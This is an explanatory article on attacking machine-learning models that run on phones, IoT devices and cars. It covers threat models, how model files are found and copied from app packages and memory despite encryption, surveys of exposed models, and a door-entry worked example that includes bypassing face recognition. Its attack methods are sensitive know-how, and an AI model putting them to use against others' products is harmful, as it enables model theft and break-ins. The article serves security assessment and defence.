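# Attacks on AI inference systems in phones, IoT devices and vehicles

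## What runs on the device, and why it is easier to reach than the training system

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, that an optimisation procedure has tuned on examples. Phones use such models for face unlock and translation, security cameras for telling people from animals, door terminals for recognising residents, and cars for finding lanes and pedestrians. Many of these products run the model on the device instead of sending the data to a company's servers. The move from servers to devices was already well under way when Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019) reviewed it in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*. They observed that conventional security measures can protect a neural network in a data centre, but that one inside a consumer product brings many new problems.

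An inference system is the trained model together with the software, sensors and hardware that feed it inputs and act on its outputs. It is open to attacks studied in two fields. Computer security covers break-ins to the phone or car itself, and adversarial machine learning covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two fields and notes that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack.

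### Training and inference

To train a face-recognition model, a developer collects photographs labeled with the person in each, runs them through a network whose weights start out more or less random, measures how wrong each answer is, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x with weights θ, the goal of training is to find the θ that minimizes the total error over all the examples, Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ). Here yᵢ is the right answer for example xᵢ, and L measures the gap between that answer and the output.

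Inference is the use of a trained model f, whose weights θ no longer change. The device computes f(x; θ) for each new picture x, and other software acts on the output. The training system consists of the examples, the code that measures and reduces the error, and a great deal of computing power. Inference needs only f and θ, so the developer has to ship only those.

Developers usually compress a model to fit a small processor before shipping it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) defines edge inference as running a model that was trained elsewhere, and typically compressed, on a device or nearby server that gives results without contacting the cloud. A nearby server may be in a locked room, but an end device, meaning a product in the user's hands that runs the model itself, generally is not.

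### One face, from lens to lock

A door-entry unit at an apartment building, for example, is a small box with a camera, a processor and a wire to the electric lock. When a resident steps up, the door opens. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), divide systems like this into four layers. They had phone apps in mind, but the division fits the door unit reasonably well.

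The input interface layer runs from the sensor to the model's input. The camera delivers raw pixels, and preprocessing code finds the face, crops it, resizes it and rescales the colour values to the range used in training. The output is a tensor, a block of numbers in a fixed shape. Later stages use only the tensor, and nothing in it proves that it came from the camera. Security specialists therefore distinguish a presentation attack, in which someone shows the camera a photograph or a mask, from an injection attack, in which someone feeds false data into the system behind the camera.

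The next layer is the model artifact, which in practice is a file. It holds the network's structure, weights, operations, and expected input and output shapes, and often extras such as labels. Developers often apply quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They mostly use a handful of standard formats, so anyone who obtains a readable copy of such a file can run the model with a public software library.

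In the runtime execution layer, software called the runtime loads the weights from the file into memory, sets aside space for intermediate results, and assigns each operation to the main processor, the graphics processor or an accelerator, a chip built for the many multiplications in a neural network. The hardware isolation layer determines which other software on the device can observe or interfere with inference. Inference may run in the normal environment alongside other software, entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or partly in each. A TEE is a part of the processor and memory isolated from the main operating system.

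The last step is the decision whether to unlock the door. A face model typically outputs a list of a few hundred numbers that describe the face. Ordinary code compares this list with the templates that the unit stored when the residents enrolled. If the similarity to one of them passes a threshold, the code sends a signal to the lock. An attacker who can lower the threshold or send the signal directly does not need to tamper with the model.

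Two protections underlie the four layers. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets the device run only software signed by its maker. The operating system then denies ordinary programs, and usually the user, root access, which is full control over the system.

### Access on the device and access in the data centre

An outsider can send requests to a data centre and perhaps time the replies, but a customer has physical possession of the device and can examine its hardware. Isakov and colleagues rank attacks by the depth of access they require. The shallowest use the device's own sensors and network interface. Slightly deeper attacks time its responses or measure the traffic it sends. Recording power consumption or radio emission requires being near the device but does not damage it. An attacker who opens the case can probe the wires on the circuit board, including those that carry the model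 from memory to the processor. The most invasive attacks open the chip itself. They require a specialised laboratory and often destroy the chip, so one success may use up several devices, though the attacker can buy more if the product is mass-market.

In *The Android Platform Security Model* (2019), Google engineers Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues assume that an adversary may at some point gain physical control of any phone or wearable, and they extend the assumption to televisions and cars that run Android.

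An attacker also has more time and more attempts on a device than on a cloud service. A cloud service can count requests, charge for them, and block an account whose queries form a suspicious pattern. The owner of a device can run its model for hours and pay only for electricity. A phone limits failed face-unlock attempts, but the software around the model enforces that limit, so it doesn't apply to a copy of the model on a laptop. Most attempts fail while an attack is being developed. A cloud operator monitoring requests could notice those failures, but no server records attempts made locally.

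Encrypting a model file gives limited protection on a device, because the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model. According to *SoK*, a review of model extraction from devices (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), attackers who read memory assume that a plain copy will eventually appear there, however many layers of encryption the developer applies to the file, since the app could not otherwise use the model. A TEE keeps that copy in memory that the main operating system cannot read. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would remove the need for a plain copy, but it requires a lot of computation. A server also holds plain weights in memory, but an attacker has to break into the server before he can read them.

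Android does not promise to keep a model secret if the developer places it in the app package. Mayrhofer and colleagues treat the code and data in app packages as public. By publishing them, the developer has consented to anyone reading them, and the platform guarantees only that others cannot change them. Many developers seem not to have planned for this. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a large study of mobile apps, found that most of the models its researchers could extract were commercial products, including models for face recognition and for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living person.

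A manufacturer normally puts the same model into every unit of a product line, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that opening one unit gives white-box knowledge of the rest. White-box access means seeing a model's structure and weights, while black-box access means seeing only its outputs for chosen inputs. An attacker who has opened one phone can therefore have white-box knowledge of the model on a stranger's phone without touching it.

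Security fixes reach such devices late or not at all. According to *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), their firmware may go without patches for long periods while known flaws accumulate. A cloud operator fixes a flaw once, on its own machines, whereas Mayrhofer and colleagues describe an Android market in which hundreds of manufacturers make tens of thousands of different devices, and some only put their label on another company's hardware and firmware. Updating a door unit may depend on a caretaker who does not know that updates exist. The delay matters little for model theft, because replacing the model on the device does not remove the copy from the thief's computer.

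### What an attacker does not get from the device

An attacker who copies a model gets f and θ. The examples xᵢ and yᵢ, the training code and the means of producing the next version remain on the developer's machines. Designers of protections often assume that attackers cannot cross this boundary. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker fully controls the device's normal environment once the model has been installed, but cannot compromise the model's distributor or interfere with delivery. These limits on the attacker are reasonable for analysing a TEE, but they are not evidence that the distributor is secure.

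Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model and its parameters, and they call an attacker who lacks the data grey-box. Writers on device security generally use "white-box" even when the attacker lacks the data. The difference matters little for preparing adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong, because the calculation needs only f and θ. It matters more when someone has to report what a theft has exposed.

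A model's weights can also reveal information about its training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, and model inversion reconstructs something resembling a training example. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2024 membership inference attack that was 92 per cent accurate on five datasets for recognising human activities. Isakov and colleagues mention predictive keyboards whose models had memorised PIN codes and passwords. Keeping the training set in-house therefore does not by itself prevent information about it from leaking.

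Federated learning removes part of the boundary between the device and the training system, because devices take part in training. Each device computes an update to the weights from its own data, and a server combines the updates and sends the new model to every device. Isakov and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls one participating device can plant a backdoor in all of them, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Tsiatsikas and colleagues consider it harder to steal a complete model from a federated system, since the model is split among participants and aggregation protocols protect it. But they also describe the server sending the combined model back to every node, and a participant who receives the whole model seems to be in much the same position as the owner of any other device. The product's documentation should show whether devices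 contribute to training or only receive models. If they only receive models, the developer keeps control of the next version.

### The case for running the model locally

Developers accept the exposure for good reasons. A hospital may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send patient records to another company's servers. A drone or a self-driving car cannot wait for a server to reply, and has to keep working without a network connection. Isakov and colleagues add that transmitting raw data can use more of a device's power than doing at least the first stages of processing locally. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that data transfer rules in fields such as healthcare and finance exclude many cloud services. They also argue that local inference reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device.

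For the apartment building's residents, the argument for running face recognition on the device is fairly strong. Their faces are not sent to a company on every visit, and the door works when the internet connection is down. Someone who steals a door unit gets the face templates of one building, whereas someone who breaks into a central face-recognition service may reach those of every customer. Running the model on the device mostly increases the risk to the model's owner and, through copied models, to other users. Whether the cloud or the device is safer therefore depends on whose risk the developer is considering.

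### How far "easier to reach" holds

Attackers do target training systems as well. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning, in which an attacker controls part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. They include the manipulation of internet data that developers gather for large models. An attacker can do this without entering the developer's building, because the developer collects the poisoned pages. A successful attack on training is also worth more to the attacker, because a backdoor added then reaches every device with the maker's own signature, and secure boot will accept it.

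Cloud services face extraction as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly using its Claude models to improve their own through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. By the company's count, the campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation is Anthropic's own, but whoever was behind the accounts, the extraction took thousands of false identities and yielded outputs to imitate but no weights, and the provider noticed it. A person who queries a model on their own phone needs no account, and no provider is in a position to notice.

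The more serious qualification is that buying a device gives an attacker complete control over that unit but not, by itself, over anyone else's. Huang and colleagues stress that exposing a local model does not directly make a system exploitable, because the attacker may still be unable to deliver an input, alter the victim's file unnoticed, or recover the whole model. They sort attackers into three levels and judge how realistic each is.

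An input-level attacker controls the model's input during use, without touching the model or its surroundings, to get a wrong or pre-arranged answer. Huang and colleagues call this a strong and less practical assumption, since the user normally controls the input on a phone. A model-level attacker copies or alters the model file. Huang and colleagues consider this attacker often more practical, because the developer has delivered the file to every installation, including the attacker's. An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the computation while it runs, for instance by reading decrypted weights from memory. This is realistic on a device that the attacker owns and has fitted with measuring tools, but much less so on another person's running phone or in a hardware-isolated environment.

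This ranking looks right for attacks against a phone's user, but it does not hold for every product. A door unit's camera faces the street, so anyone standing in front of it can control its input, and an input-level attacker needs less access than any other attacker. The same is true of a car's cameras, which capture whatever someone has put beside the road. Even on a phone, the ranking changes when the user is the attacker. Someone trying to pass a bank's remote identity check under a false name has full control of the input.

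The judgement about model-level attackers also covers both copying a model and altering one, which are rather different acts. An attacker who copies a model on their own device has already stolen it. Altering the model there changes only that device, so to harm anyone else the attacker must get the altered version onto the victim's device, for example by persuading people to install a doctored app. Huang and colleagues concede a similar point, describing the repackaging of apps as impractical and detectable once the system is on users' devices. When a paper reports a high success rate for an attack, it is worth checking whose device the attack succeeded on.

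Attackers may move between levels. Nayan and colleagues give the example of an Android app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes. The attacker unpacks the app and finds the model encrypted. She runs the app and tries to read the model from memory, but the developer has confined it to a TEE. She then records the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the system, but the developer has scrambled it. Finally, she queries the model and trains a substitute on its answers. The developer in the example counters each attempt with a separate defence. Real developers who have deployed only one of these defences remain exposed to the other attacks.

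### Owner, thief, malicious app, remote attacker

The levels describe what an attacker touches. Who he is determines where he can start.

A device's owner has time, tools, the right to open the case, and often a way to get root access. Published security claims tend to cover less against such an attacker. Mayrhofer and colleagues limit the Android security model to devices that comply with the platform's specification, and a phone no longer complies once someone has broken the isolation between its programs. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), a paper on small microcontrollers, assumes an attacker with physical access who can read an unprotected model from flash memory. But it excludes side channels (information leaked by timing, power use or radio emission), fault injection (physical disturbance that makes a chip miscompute) and invasive changes to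 the hardware. Researchers need such limits to prove anything, but an owner with a good laboratory can ignore them, so anyone buying the protection should ask which attackers its designers left out.

A thief usually wants the data on the device and may have to get past a screen lock. Mayrhofer and colleagues treat a switched-off phone, a locked phone and an unlocked phone as separate threats. They associate the unlocked phone more with a border official or an abusive partner than with a pickpocket.

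A malicious app runs on the victim's device, but the operating system confines it to a sandbox. It can misuse the interfaces that the system and other apps offer, imitate another app's screen, or read what that screen displays. To read another app's memory, which holds the model weights, it generally has to exploit a flaw in the operating system to gain root access.

A remote attacker has no physical access to the device, but can listen to network traffic, alter it, or send content, such as a media file, that exploits a fault in the code that processes it. This access is limited, but it can extend to many devices. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a single choke point in a large network can use it against many devices, whereas an attack over short-range radio requires going to each one.

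An attacker can hold several of these positions towards different units of the same product. For example, they may own one unit and do the difficult work on it at a workbench, but have only a passer-by's access to the unit on the victim's wall. An assessment that considers only what a passer-by could learn from the installed unit will underestimate this attacker.

### The door-entry unit as a worked example

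Suppose the unit recognises faces locally, stores the residents' templates, logs entries, and receives updates from its maker over the internet. Suppose it also runs a version of Android on which the building's management can install other software, such as an app for parcel deliveries.

| Asset | Attacker | Access needed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file: structure and weights | A competitor, or someone preparing a break-in | An identical unit from a shop, and a way past the guards on its storage or memory | The maker loses its investment; the attacker gains a white-box copy for rehearsal |
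| Residents' face templates | Thief | This building's own unit, with storage that he can read or decrypt | Biometric data of every resident leaks, and nobody can issue them new faces |
| Camera input | Visitor at the door | A place in front of the lens | Entry as a resident, if the false face passes |
| Data between camera and model | Malicious app on the unit | A flaw in the operating system that gives root access | A recorded or synthetic face enters the computation without passing the lens |
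| Model, threshold or comparison code | Dishonest installer | Permission to write to this unit, and a way around its signature checks | The door opens for one extra face, while residents notice nothing |
| Entry log and live picture | Remote attacker | A flaw in the unit's network service | Knowledge of who is at home and when |
| Signal to the lock | Burglar with tools | The wiring behind the unit | The door opens with no face at all |
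| Updates | Remote attacker | The maker's update server and signing key | An altered model reaches every building at once |
| Availability | Vandal | Reach of the lens or the power supply | Residents stand outside, or use a fallback that may be weaker |

The entries in the table differ widely in likelihood, which the table does not show. If an installer leaves the lock's wire exposed on the street side, a burglar who can reach it is unlikely to bother with adversarial examples, so the model's quality hardly matters. Theft of the signing key would do by far the most damage, but the key is held in the maker's own infrastructure, so physical access to the door unit gives an attacker little help in stealing it.

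Model theft harms the maker first, but it can also put residents at risk when combined with an attack on the camera. Nayan and colleagues warn that leaked models can let attackers bypass face authentication. An attacker would buy a unit, copy its model, and use the copy to prepare a false face. He would then present that face to the camera at the entrance, needing no access beyond a place in front of the lens. The bought unit holds the same weights as the installed one but none of its face templates, so he must still find a likeness of a resident elsewhere.

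## Checking whether the model can be copied from files or memory

An assessor usually starts with the installation files, because checking them takes little effort and doesn't require a running device. Anyone can download a phone app from its store, and many manufacturers publish updates to their firmware (the software image that a device starts from). If the package contains a readable model, model extraction (obtaining a copy without the owner's permission) requires little more than unpacking the package. If the package contains only an encrypted model, the assessor runs the product and looks for a decrypted copy in memory.

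### Recognising a model file

Model files are easier to find than most secrets in a program because most use one of a handful of standard formats. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) attributes this to the inference engine, the part of the runtime that reads the file and does the arithmetic. Tuning an engine to many different chips is expensive, so most companies use one of a few existing engines, most of which are open-source. Each engine requires its own file layout, often with an identifying mark, so a scanner can search for that layout regardless of the file's name.

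A file's location can also help identify it as a model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) reports that most models in Android apps sit in one of two standard folders for bundled resources. The inference engine's library typically contains the name of its framework, such as TensorFlow Lite or Caffe, so an assessor who finds the library knows to look for a model even when no file resembles one.

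For their 2021 study *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues built ModelXRay, a scanner that relies on such clues. When they checked 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear convention for naming model files. ModelXRay therefore combines file names with folder names and the presence of a machine-learning library. It discards files that are very small or have an unlikely file extension, such as one used for pictures.

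ModelXRay separates encrypted models from readable ones by measuring each file's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. H reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 possible byte values are equally common. Encryption makes bytes look random, and the sampled encrypted models scored very close to 8, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also score high, so ModelXRay excludes them by file type. Still, of 23 Google Play apps that it had marked as containing encrypted models, two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning.

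A scan that finds no model is weaker evidence than a scan that finds one. ModelXRay missed 30 of 219 apps known to use machine learning because their frameworks were not on its list. Sun and colleagues found another 109 apps that contained a machine-learning library but no model, and concluded that these apps download the model after installation.

Quantisation does not hide the weights either. In the usual scheme, a developer picks a scale s and a zero point z and replaces each weight w with the whole number w_q = round(w/s + z), limited to the range of the smaller format. The engine needs s and z, so the file contains them too, and anyone with the file can compute w ≈ s(w_q − z). With s = 0.02 and z = 10, for example, a weight of 0.513 becomes 36 and comes back as 0.52. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt a quantised model from a Google service this way and observed no significant difference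 between its behaviour and the original's.

### How many apps leave the model readable

*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) was the first broad survey and covered 16,500 of the most popular Android apps. Nayan and colleagues report that the survey's tool extracted 211 models, of which 19.2 per cent were encrypted and 39.2 per cent were obfuscated (rewritten to be hard to interpret).

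Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. They found on-device machine learning in 1,468 of them, and 602 of those, or 41 per cent, did not encrypt their models. Only 26 per cent of the machine-learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66 per cent on 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied more than three-quarters of the machine-learning apps in the sample. The researchers also found that 4,254 of 6,522 models were unprotected, which is 65 per cent, although the paper gives the figure as 77 per cent.

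Paindavoine, Despres and Sabt (2023) presented an open-source scanner, ModelHunter, in *Your Mind is Mine*. They found that 10 per cent of models were encrypted and that developers increasingly used proprietary frameworks. They describe protection as rising compared with earlier studies, which is hard to reconcile with the survey by Xu and colleagues, where 19.2 per cent of models were encrypted. Different definitions of encryption may explain part of the discrepancy. Xu's team counted a model as encrypted if a standard parser could not read it, and Sun and colleagues object that this also includes customised formats and bundles of several models.

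Nayan and colleagues later ran ModelXRay on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023. It found about 16,500 models, of which 48.81 per cent were readable, and the readable share grew over the period. Removing duplicates left about 3,000 models, of which 33.83 per cent were readable, so readable models evidently recur across apps more often than unreadable ones.

In DeMistify, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) tried to reuse apps' models for their own purposes, whether or not they could read the model files. They tested 1,511 top Google Play apps that use on-device machine learning and succeeded with 1,250, or 82.73 per cent.

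These figures are now out of date, but newer papers still cite them. For example, *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering compiled models, uses Sun's numbers for how many apps protect their models. The most recent large count covers only Apple's own software. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles that Apple ships for its own use and found learned parameters in plain form in 368 of them.

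| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 popular Android apps | Encrypted models | 19.2% of 211 |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 apps from three Android stores | Apps with unencrypted models | 602 of 1,468 (41%) |
| Paindavoine and colleagues | Android apps | Encrypted models | 10% |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 Android apps, 2020–2023 | Readable models | 48.81% of all, 33.83% of unique ones |
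| Ren and colleagues | 1,511 top Google Play apps with on-device models | Apps whose model the researchers could run | 1,250 (82.73%) |
| Agyemang and colleagues | 1,137 Apple model files and bundles | Items with weights in plain form | 368 (32%) |

The rows do not form a trend, because some count apps and others count models, and the samples come from different stores. They also do not show how many of the readable models were worth protecting. Huang and colleagues describe research that matched models in Android apps to very similar ones in TensorFlow Hub, a public collection. A developer who leaves such a model readable reveals little that was secret. Still, given these counts, an assessor should expect to find a readable model fairly often.

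Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors whose apps had leaked models and received five replies. One vendor had not known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect them.

### Encryption and the copy in memory

Encryption at rest protects a model only while it is in storage. To run the model, the app obtains the key, decrypts the file into memory and passes the result to the inference engine. The engine needs the unencrypted weights, so someone with root access can copy them at that point. Guyomard and colleagues point out that downloading the model for each use, without storing it, does not prevent this, because the engine still receives a readable model.

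The key can also be a weakness, because an app that works offline must have it on the device. Sun and colleagues found that developers who had bought a commercial model usually shipped the model and its unprotected licence in the same package. The supplier's software checked that licence before decrypting the model. They found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and suspected illegal use.

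To test how well encryption protected models, the same researchers built ModelXtractor, which monitors a running app and searches its memory for data structured like a model. They deliberately kept the tool simple, to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no great skill. They selected 82 apps with encrypted models and tried to use the machine-learning feature in each. They couldn't get the feature to run in 53 apps, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the remaining 29.

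The paper reports a success rate of 66 per cent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent. Across all 82 apps, the rate is 22 per cent. The higher rate is a better guide to whether encryption protects a running model, while the lower rate is better for estimating how often a quick attempt on an arbitrary app will succeed. Both rates are imprecise because the sample was small and the researchers chose the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models.

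In most of the successful cases, ModelXtractor found the decrypted model just as the app was about to release the memory that held it, because the app had not erased the model after using it. Developers can shorten this exposure by overwriting the memory promptly, but they cannot eliminate the exposure entirely.

Extra layers of encryption did not help either. One loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled them, and encrypted the bundle, but the researchers still found the unencrypted models in memory. The developers of a malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand app features it takes as input, assuming that nobody could use the model without knowing them. The researchers recovered the decrypted list at run time, which gave them the input format.

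Recovering one model can affect many unrelated apps, because developers often license face recognition or document reading from a specialist supplier and ship the same encrypted file. Sun and colleagues found one liveness-detection model in 81 apps and counted 347 apps affected by the 18 recovered models. An attacker can target whichever app containing the model is easiest to run and inspect. A bank that guards its app carefully does little to keep a licensed model secret if a less protected photo app contains the same file.

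Encryption is still worth using, and it adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. They also consider even traditional encryption highly effective against large-scale extraction. A script can unpack thousands of apps unattended, but reading a model from memory requires getting each app to run it, and Sun's team allowed two hours per app for that. A competitor who wants one particular model will probably spend the two hours, but someone collecting models indiscriminately will move on to the many apps whose models are unencrypted.

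An attacker who only wants to use the model, such as a competitor seeking free face recognition, may not need a readable copy. Ren and colleagues used DeMistify to locate the model in an app, identify the code that prepares its input and runs it, and generate scripts that call that code on demand. The app's own code then does whatever decryption and preprocessing the model requires. This method gives the attacker the model's outputs but not necessarily its weights, so by itself it provides only black-box access.

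### Models compiled into program code

Some developers compile the network into a library of machine code instead of shipping a model file, so a scanner that looks for model formats finds nothing. The package still contains the weights as data, but not the list of layers that describes how to use them.

Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, which reconstructs models from programs produced by the open-source compiler TVM. It recovers the order in which the network's operations feed into one another, then uses machine learning to infer from the machine code what each operation is and how the developer configured it. From this, it regenerates a model that an attacker can train further. This is possible because a compiler repeatedly translates the same few kinds of layer in recognisable patterns. *NeuroDeX* assumes the same kind of attacker, one who holds a compiled model and wants to recover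 the original.

Copying a compiled model takes more skill, but its weights are still on the device. An assessor who finds a machine-learning library but no model file should check the program for large blocks of numerical data before concluding that the model is elsewhere. An attacker who cannot reverse the compilation can still call the compiled function and collect its outputs.

### Models from Apple and Google

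Large vendors also leave models readable, including those in their operating systems. Google's Messages app uses SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024, to detect and blur pictures containing nudity. Guyomard and colleagues at Skyld AI, which specialises in protecting models, found SafetyCore's model among the service's downloaded files, unencrypted and in a standard format, so they did not need to examine memory.

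The researchers then had to work out how to use the model. Its input had the shape 224 × 224 × 3, which suggested a colour picture, and its output was four numbers. When they fed it explicit pictures, some of these numbers rose above 0.5, but all four stayed below 0.5 for harmless pictures. They inferred that the model was a filter for explicit pictures, and went on to prepare pictures that it misjudged on a real phone.

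Agyemang and colleagues searched Apple's platforms much more widely. They took models from six system images for iPhones, iPads, Apple TV and Macs, and from two devices, one of them virtual. Apple distributes its firmware publicly, so anyone can obtain most of this material without owning an Apple device. Of the 1,137 items they found, 368 had plain weights. The other 769 were not necessarily encrypted, because the analyser recognised no encryption in any of the storage formats and many of these files needed a dedicated parser. The total also overstates the number of different models, because Apple ships identical files on several platforms. The researchers also acknowledge that 43 of the 281 blocks of data they counted as readable weights passed the test only on samples in which every number was the same. Excluding those blocks cuts the volume of exposed data from about 370 to 177 MiB.

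Many of Apple's models exist only in compiled bundles, for which there is no public decompiler. The researchers wrote a converter and turned 155 of 855 bundles into models that standard software could load and run. Those 155 still described the network in Apple's intermediate language, a form between the original model and machine code. The researchers also found Apple's weights for Siri's wake-word detector, the network that listens for the spoken command. Apple had published a general description of that system, but the file showed its exact layers.

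Apple reproduced a crash the researchers had reported, but declined to treat it or two smaller leaks of internal information as security vulnerabilities, because none crossed a security boundary. These reports did not include the readable weights. Apple protects system files from alteration by checking a cryptographic seal when the device starts, but the seal does not prevent anyone from reading them.

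Researchers have studied third-party iPhone apps less than Android ones. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Hu and colleagues, who identified models in iOS apps by the file extensions of Core ML, Apple's machine-learning framework, and used the Android versions of those apps to prepare attacks on the iOS ones. An iPhone app with a well-protected model may have an Android counterpart that exposes a similar one, so an assessment should cover both. Apple offers developers encryption for Core ML models, but like any encryption at rest, it doesn't protect a model once it is decrypted for use.

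An app may use a language model without containing it. According to *On-Device Language Models* (2024), Android offers Google's Gemini Nano to apps as a system feature, and a system component called AICore distributes the model. Scanning such an app will not find the weights, so the assessor has to identify the component that holds them. Agyemang's collection from Apple included an 18.2 MiB model for completing program code but no large language model.

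Other developers ship open-weight language models, which anyone may download from the publisher. The mobile game described in *Less Is More* (2026), for example, ran models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Copying such a file exposes nothing new unless the developer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on private data). In that case, an attacker can sometimes use the public original to recover the private weights. Huang and colleagues describe one such attack, ArrowMatch, on language models that run partly inside a TEE, where the owners had disguised the weights left outside it. The attackers recovered the private weights by treating the disguised weights as vectors and comparing their directions with those of the public model's weights.

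### Why recovery fails

Nayan and colleagues tested ModelXtractor on newer apps. Of the models they had collected, only 27 unique ones were both encrypted and in a format the tool supported. They tried the tool on ten of these, picked at random, and recovered no complete, useful model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude from this that advanced extraction can work on a test bench but often fails on real apps.

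The reasons for the ten failures matter more than the number. Some apps resisted the tool's attempts to observe them, and others never ran their models. Several required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. Requiring a local bank account stops a graduate student in another country but not a local fraudster who already has one, so failures of this kind are weak evidence of how well the developer has protected the model.

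Unfamiliar formats are a bigger obstacle, because a tool that searches memory needs a description of a model's format to find where the model begins and ends. ModelXtractor relied on the typical structure of a few common formats. For unknown ones, it looked for a block of memory as large as the encrypted file, on the assumption that programmers usually reserve the same amount of space for the decrypted version. It recovered models from 11 of the 16 running apps that used SenseTime's software, but from none of the three that used Tencent's NCNN. Nayan and colleagues report that the frameworks researchers favour have lost market share while new ones keep appearing, so older tools recognise less and less. Huang and colleagues say that custom encryption may also make a model stored on a device hard to recover. Such obstacles last until somebody documents the format, and Paindavoine and colleagues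 found proprietary frameworks easy to reverse-engineer because their makers had done little to disguise the code.

Even a complete set of weights can be useless without the software that prepares the input. Apple's filter for unwanted text messages has separate versions for different countries. The Indian-English version accepts ordinary text, and when Agyemang and colleagues ran it in a small test, it classified all 20 messages correctly. The US-English version requires a block of numbers, and the researchers could not find the component that turns text into those numbers in anything they had collected. They used their own component instead, and warn that the results do not measure Apple's real filter. The Brazilian version failed to load at first because the device had not yet downloaded a separate component, but it worked in a later session.

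An attacker who has the weights may also need to convert them into a format that supports further analysis. This has become easier. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a framework that converted 92.6 per cent of 244 real-world TensorFlow Lite models.

### What each result says about the product

If an assessor finds a readable face-recognition model in the firmware of the door-entry unit from the previous section, the model should count as public, along with any labels, thresholds or preprocessing code stored next to it. Apple's US-English message filter, for example, included a readable file that set the threshold for promotional messages at 0.85. The assessor should still ask where the model came from. If the maker downloaded it from a public collection, the loss is small. If the maker licensed it, the supplier also has an interest in protecting it. Sun and colleagues quote $50,000 to $200,000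 a year for an offline licence from the face-recognition company Face++.

If the firmware contains only an encrypted model but an unencrypted copy turns up in memory, the encryption stops people who only download the firmware, but not someone who buys a unit and gains root access to it. The report should state how long it took to recover the model and what access was required, because the encryption makes copying harder only by requiring that time and access. It should also state whether every unit uses the same model.

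A memory search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If the model never ran during the test, the result is inconclusive, and the assessor should ask the maker for a test account or a unit with the feature switched on. If the model ran but the tool failed to recognise it, the product has withstood that tool, though a specialist with more time might still find the model. If the maker keeps the weights inside a TEE, the search covered the wrong memory, and the remaining question is whether the TEE leaks through side channels.

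If a search finds no model, the tester can unplug the network cable and see whether recognition still works. If it stops, the model may be on a server. If it continues, the weights are on the device, either in a file downloaded later, in a system component, or compiled into the program.

An assessor who finds a copy should run it. ModelXtractor checked that a recovered file had the structure of a model and matched the encrypted file in size, which shows that it is probably the right file but not that it works. A better check is to give the copy and the door unit the same photographs and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, the cause may be a missing step, such as cropping the face or adjusting its colour, and an attacker who has the unit's software can look for that step there.

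## Checking whether the model leaks through its answers or its hardware

Suppose the door unit's firmware contains only an encrypted model, which the unit decrypts inside a TEE that a memory search cannot reach. The unit still gives an answer for each face it scans, and its chip draws power, emits radio waves and fetches data while computing it. An attacker can try to work out the model from the answers or from these signals. Nayan and colleagues found that both approaches suit only a few models at a time.

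### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no decisions, shows how answers can give away weights. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability p. The relation between them is

log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and log is the natural logarithm. An attacker who sees p can compute the left-hand side. The right-hand side has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

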